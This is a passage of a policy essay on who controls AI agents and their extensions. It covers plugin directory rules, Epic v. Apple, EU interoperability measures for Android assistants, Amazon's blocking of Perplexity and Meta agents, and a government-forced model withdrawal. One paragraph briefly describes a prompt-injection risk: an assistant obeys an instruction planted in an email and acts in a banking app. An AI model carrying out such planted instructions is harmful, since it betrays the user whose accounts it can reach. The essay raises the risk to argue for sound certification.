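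Some of OpenAI's plugin rules shut out lawful businesses. A licensed pharmacy can't sell insulin through a ChatGPT plugin, and a shop can't sell pepper spray even where it is legal. OpenAI requires plugins to suit users as young as 13, which explains some of these bans. The bans matter less if users can add the pharmacy's connector by hand, since they then lose only some convenience. If the plugin directory were the only route, OpenAI would decide what anyone's agent could buy.

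OpenAI also gives other companies a veto over some plugins, because it won't approve those that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. This protects users from strangers who want their passwords, but a mail provider with its own assistant could use the rule to keep a rival plugin out of the directory by refusing to authorise it.

### Epic v. Apple

Courts have spent years on a similar dispute about phones. Epic Games sued Apple in 2020 after Apple removed Epic's game *Fortnite* from the App Store. The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding* recounts that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely sided with Apple on federal antitrust law, but found that Apple had broken California law by stopping developers from pointing customers to other ways to pay. In 2021 she ordered Apple to allow buttons and links to those other payment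 options.

Apple allowed the links in January 2024 but charged developers for using them. According to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), Apple took 27% of any purchase made within seven days of a user tapping a link, or 12% from small developers and on subscriptions after the first year. On a $4.99 purchase, 27% is $1.35, and the developer still had to pay someone else to process the card. Apple also restricted where developers could place the links, how they looked and how they were worded, as IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports.

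The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and banned any commission on these purchases. In December, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on fees went too far. Apple may recover costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support the links, but only after the lower court approves a rate.

The case is still open. In August 2026, the Supreme Court paused the fee proceedings, but Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours* reports that the pause lasted about a day. Apple then proposed fees of 15% for most apps, 10% for subscription renewals and partner programmes, and 5% for small businesses. Epic argues that Apple's own numbers support a fee of zero. Until a court sets a rate, Apple collects nothing on these purchases in the US.

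The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. According to MLex's *US Supreme Court to review Epic Games-Apple injunction compliance dispute* (2026), the only question before the Court is whether a court can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order that doesn't mention what the company did. Apple (2026) stresses in its brief that the order's text "does not address commissions at all". If Apple wins, it must still allow the links, but it will have more room to charge for them.

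The dispute shows anyone writing rules for agents how a gatekeeper can obey an order to open a route and then make that route unattractive. Suppose a regulator required a platform to list rival mail plugins. The platform could comply and then charge for each call to "send mail", put a frightening warning on the rivals, or have its model choose the built-in feature whenever a user didn't name a plugin. An order would work better if it specified the result, for example that a user who prefers a rival plugin can use it with no more steps and at no greater cost than the platform's own.

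OpenAI's ban on checkout links closely resembles the rule that Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to drop. Her order binds only Apple, so it doesn't make OpenAI's rule unlawful, but a similar complaint about agents might begin with a ban like this.

### Rival assistants on Android

The European Union's Digital Markets Act sets duties for the largest platforms in advance. It led Apple to accept other companies' app stores on iPhones, and in July 2026 the EU applied it directly to AI assistants.

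The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced binding measures to give rival AI services the same access to Android as Google's own, such as Gemini. The measures cover 11 features, which according to BTW Media include waking an assistant by voice, using information about what is happening on the device, acting across apps, and running models on the phone. Google must include most of the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. PPC Land (2026) adds that about 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, and that rival assistants previously had only partial access to these functions.

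*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper published two weeks before the final decision, called the Commission's April draft well targeted because it covered the access points that determine whether an assistant can work properly on a phone.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that the final version of the decision now restricts five of the features and has Google run the certification scheme for companies that want to use them. It argues that this gives Google back discretion the draft had taken away. The paper counts 12 features in the decision and the European Commission counts 11, but the difference doesn't affect the objection.

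Some kind of certification is reasonable, because an assistant that can act across apps could read a planted instruction in an email and carry it out in a banking app. But Google would be certifying Gemini's competitors. Google could publish the criteria and apply them to Gemini as well, or an independent body could run the tests. Either would keep unsafe assistants away from the most sensitive functions without leaving the decision entirely to a company that gains from refusing competitors.

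Setting duties in advance is faster than punishing past conduct. The Commission ruled against Google over its conduct with Android in 2018, but the EU's highest court did not confirm the €4.125 billion fine until 2 July 2026. Google has just over a year to carry out most of the new measures. That is still a long wait for a small company with a rival assistant, but the company could plausibly survive it.

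### Whether a shop can refuse a customer's agent

A website can still block an agent that has every permission from its platform and its user. In *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) gives three reasons: there are security concerns, the agent is mistaken for a program that copies web pages in bulk, or the site's owner has decided to keep agents out.

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about the last of these. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click; only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

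Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that Amazon could have used to identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon won a temporary ban in March 2026.

Both sides presented the case as about more than one browser. In the appeal briefs summarised in Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle rivals in AI, while Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law. Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI supported Perplexity by joining EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute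 and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court considered the assistant a tool the user was using to access Amazon. It worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The court rejected another attempt by Amazon on 10 September.

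The ruling gives agents less protection than it may appear to. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. An earlier case shows the danger for Perplexity. The data company hiQ won an appeal under the anti-hacking law over its copying of public LinkedIn pages, but later lost on breach of contract. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

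Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September, it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that shoppers saw a message saying an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. The next day, Amazon filed a new complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

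Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, explains that Amazon didn't use robots.txt, the file where sites ordinarily list unwanted automated visitors by name, because Muse had no name to list. The anti-hacking law may still be available to Amazon, although Manic considers it unavailable after the Perplexity ruling. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a different design would change the result, and Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, while Perplexity's Comet acts through the user's own browser. OpenAI's dots also have their own cloud computers, so they could face the same uncertainty.

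Amazon's complaints about Muse mix safety with business:

- Muse doesn't identify itself, which makes it harder for Amazon to tell a customer's agent from a thief's.
- Muse appears to capture and store customers' passwords, according to Amazon. Meta says that the agent uses them from secure storage without seeing them.
- Muse collects data from customers' accounts, Amazon alleges.
- Agents bypass Amazon's personalised pages, so they may show people products that don't fit their shopping history.

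The first two are real security concerns, although Amazon and Meta disagree about the facts of the second. The last is mostly a commercial concern. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) cites Forbes's suggestion that Amazon is protecting its advertising business, which earned $68 billion last year, about a tenth of Amazon's revenue. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable pushchair bypasses the sponsored results that advertisers pay for.

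In its statement, Amazon also makes an argument that goes beyond security. It compares Muse to a food delivery app and argues that such services should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. On that view, Amazon could refuse even an agent that identified itself and never handled passwords. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says that if sites can enforce any barrier they write into their terms, ordinary people could face legal trouble for visiting a page in the wrong way. But sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, and Goldman expects them to claim more of it than they need. He also asks whether Amazon might bring claims against Perplexity's customers after the ruling.

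The food delivery comparison is weaker than it first appears. A delivery app sends its own customers' orders to a restaurant and changes how the restaurant works. An agent that signs in to a shopper's existing account does what the shopper could do herself, so she has a stronger claim to decide how she does it. Her claim is weaker if the agent visits thousands of pages a minute or collects data for its maker.

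A fair rule would require an agent to identify itself and its maker, stay within its user's account, and browse at a reasonable speed. The site could block an agent that broke these conditions if it gave the reason. Identification would also help with the mistaken blocks that Parvez describes. But identification alone isn't enough, because a site that objects to all agents could use it to block them more easily. Agents have little reason to identify themselves unless sites accept some limit on blocking them.

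The same question would arise with the mail plugin if a mail provider allowed access only to its own assistant. Any permission its customers gave another agent would then have no effect.

### When the state withdraws a model

A state can force the withdrawal of the model itself, which no catalogue controls. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

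Withdrawing a model affects every agent that runs on it, whatever extensions the agent has. A mail agent on one of those models would have stopped working or switched to another model on 12 June. If it switched, its record of sending mail correctly would no longer have justified letting it send without approval. The user could do nothing about the order, since the department was dealing with Anthropic. A platform can reduce the disruption by testing a second model in advance, preferably one from another company.

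The right number of gatekeepers also depends partly on state power. A government that wants to ban an extension needs to give only one order if a single platform controls every installation, but many if people use separate catalogues. Being able to ban an extension with one order is useful when it steals invoices but dangerous when it helps journalists hide from the police. A developer whose government dislikes her software is therefore safer where no single company can switch it off, even if she trusts the company.

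### Remedies and their costs

Most ways of limiting a gatekeeper's power also give attackers something, but the amounts vary a great deal.

| Remedy | Cost in safety | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons for each removal | Attackers learn what gave them away | She can judge the decision but not change it |
| Appeals to the gatekeeper | Reviewers spend time on attackers' appeals | Nothing, if only publishers can appeal |
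| Outside review of removals | Small if a block stays in force during the review | A place to complain, if the reviewer hears users |
| Several competing catalogues | A malicious extension gets more chances to be listed | She chooses whose review to trust |
| Shared block lists | A careless choice of lists leaves her exposed | She chooses who can disable her extensions |
| Emergency powers that expire | A dangerous extension may come back too soon | She decides once the power lapses |

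Publishing reasons for removals has few drawbacks because a platform can give the reason without the technical evidence. For example, it could announce immediately that it removed version 2.3 of a mail plugin for copying messages, but keep the detection method private for a month. It should also state whether each removal was for safety, for breaking a commercial rule, or because a government ordered it. Outsiders could then notice if a platform removed several mail plugins in the same month it launched its own mail feature.

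OpenAI offers two kinds of appeal. If its review team rejects a plugin, the team emails the reason, and the publisher can reply with an argument for reconsidering. If an automated scan holds back a change to a tool in a listed plugin, the publisher can select "Appeal" and explain why the finding is wrong. The review team then considers all the changes held from that scan together.

The second route is inconvenient for honest publishers because OpenAI pauses automatic updates from the server during the appeal. A publisher who wants to make a change has to withdraw the appeal, update the server and ask for another scan. The appeal doesn't cover changes to the package, the sign-in method or the server's general instructions. OpenAI sensibly suggests that correcting a valid finding is usually faster, but a publisher may therefore find it easier to accept a doubtful finding than to contest it.

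In both cases, OpenAI reviews its own decision and states no deadline. Both routes also deal with approving something new, whereas removing a live plugin does a publisher more harm. Anthropic's directory terms are harsher because they exclude any liability for removals and provide no appeal. Anthropic could promise a reason and a second reviewer within a week and still be free to act quickly.

Courts can provide outside review, but Epic's case has lasted more than six years. A standing panel of security experts and consumer representatives could decide in days. An extension removed for safety should stay blocked during the review, but one removed for commercial reasons, such as a ban on selling subscriptions, should stay available, because waiting a week would put nobody at risk. A gatekeeper would then be tempted to label commercial removals as safety removals, so the panel should check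 the label first.

### How competing catalogues change the risk

Competition between catalogues affects safety in a more complicated way than the common claim that it makes extensions less safe. For example, suppose each catalogue misses 10% of malicious extensions and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones, independently of the others.

With one catalogue, a malicious extension has a 10% chance of reaching everyone. With five catalogues of equal size, the chance that at least one lists it is:

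1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

But each catalogue serves only a fifth of the users, so on average, 10% of users are still exposed. Exposure of all users becomes very unlikely. The harmless publisher gains most, because her chance of being refused everywhere falls from 2% to 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion.

Real catalogues would do worse than this. Several may use the same scanner and make the same mistakes, which would bring the results closer to those of a single catalogue. An attacker whose extension gets into one catalogue can also persuade people to switch to that catalogue, as phone scammers persuade victims to sideload apps. A one-day wait before the new catalogue's extensions can reach private data would limit this.

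Competition also has to exist in practice. If adding a second catalogue takes ten steps, or the agent searches only its maker's catalogue by default, most people will never use another. Claude Code's update settings have a similar effect, because automatic updates are on by default only for Anthropic's own marketplaces. Leaving them off is reasonable for an unknown marketplace, but it makes a rival with a good record less safe, since its users may miss security fixes.

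Shared block lists would let competing catalogues benefit from each other's discoveries. A security company, a public body and several catalogues could publish their bans in a common format, and each user would choose whose bans her agent obeys. The platform should turn on one or two reputable lists by default, because many people will never choose. An employer could require a minimum set of lists for work accounts.

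A block list can stop code from running but can't install any. An attacker who took over a list could disable the mail plugin for everyone who followed that list, but he couldn't replace the plugin with malware. He could, however, ban a security tool shortly before an attack. An agent should therefore tell its user which list caused a block and let her override the block, unless several independent lists identify the file as malware.

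Emergency powers should expire because a gatekeeper has little incentive to review a block once complaints stop. A platform could let one reviewer disable a mail plugin immediately, but it would have to confirm the block with evidence within seven days. If it didn't, the agent should show the user the original reason for the block and ask whether she wants to turn the plugin back on. A dangerous plugin could still return this way, but the risk is much lower than if the plugin restarted automatically.

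The same principle could apply to states. Under a seven-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to renew its June order twice, on 19 and 26 June, to keep Anthropic's models offline until 1 July. Each time, the department could have been required to give a public reason and submit any secret evidence to a judge. It might have had good grounds both times, in which case the models would have stayed offline just as long.
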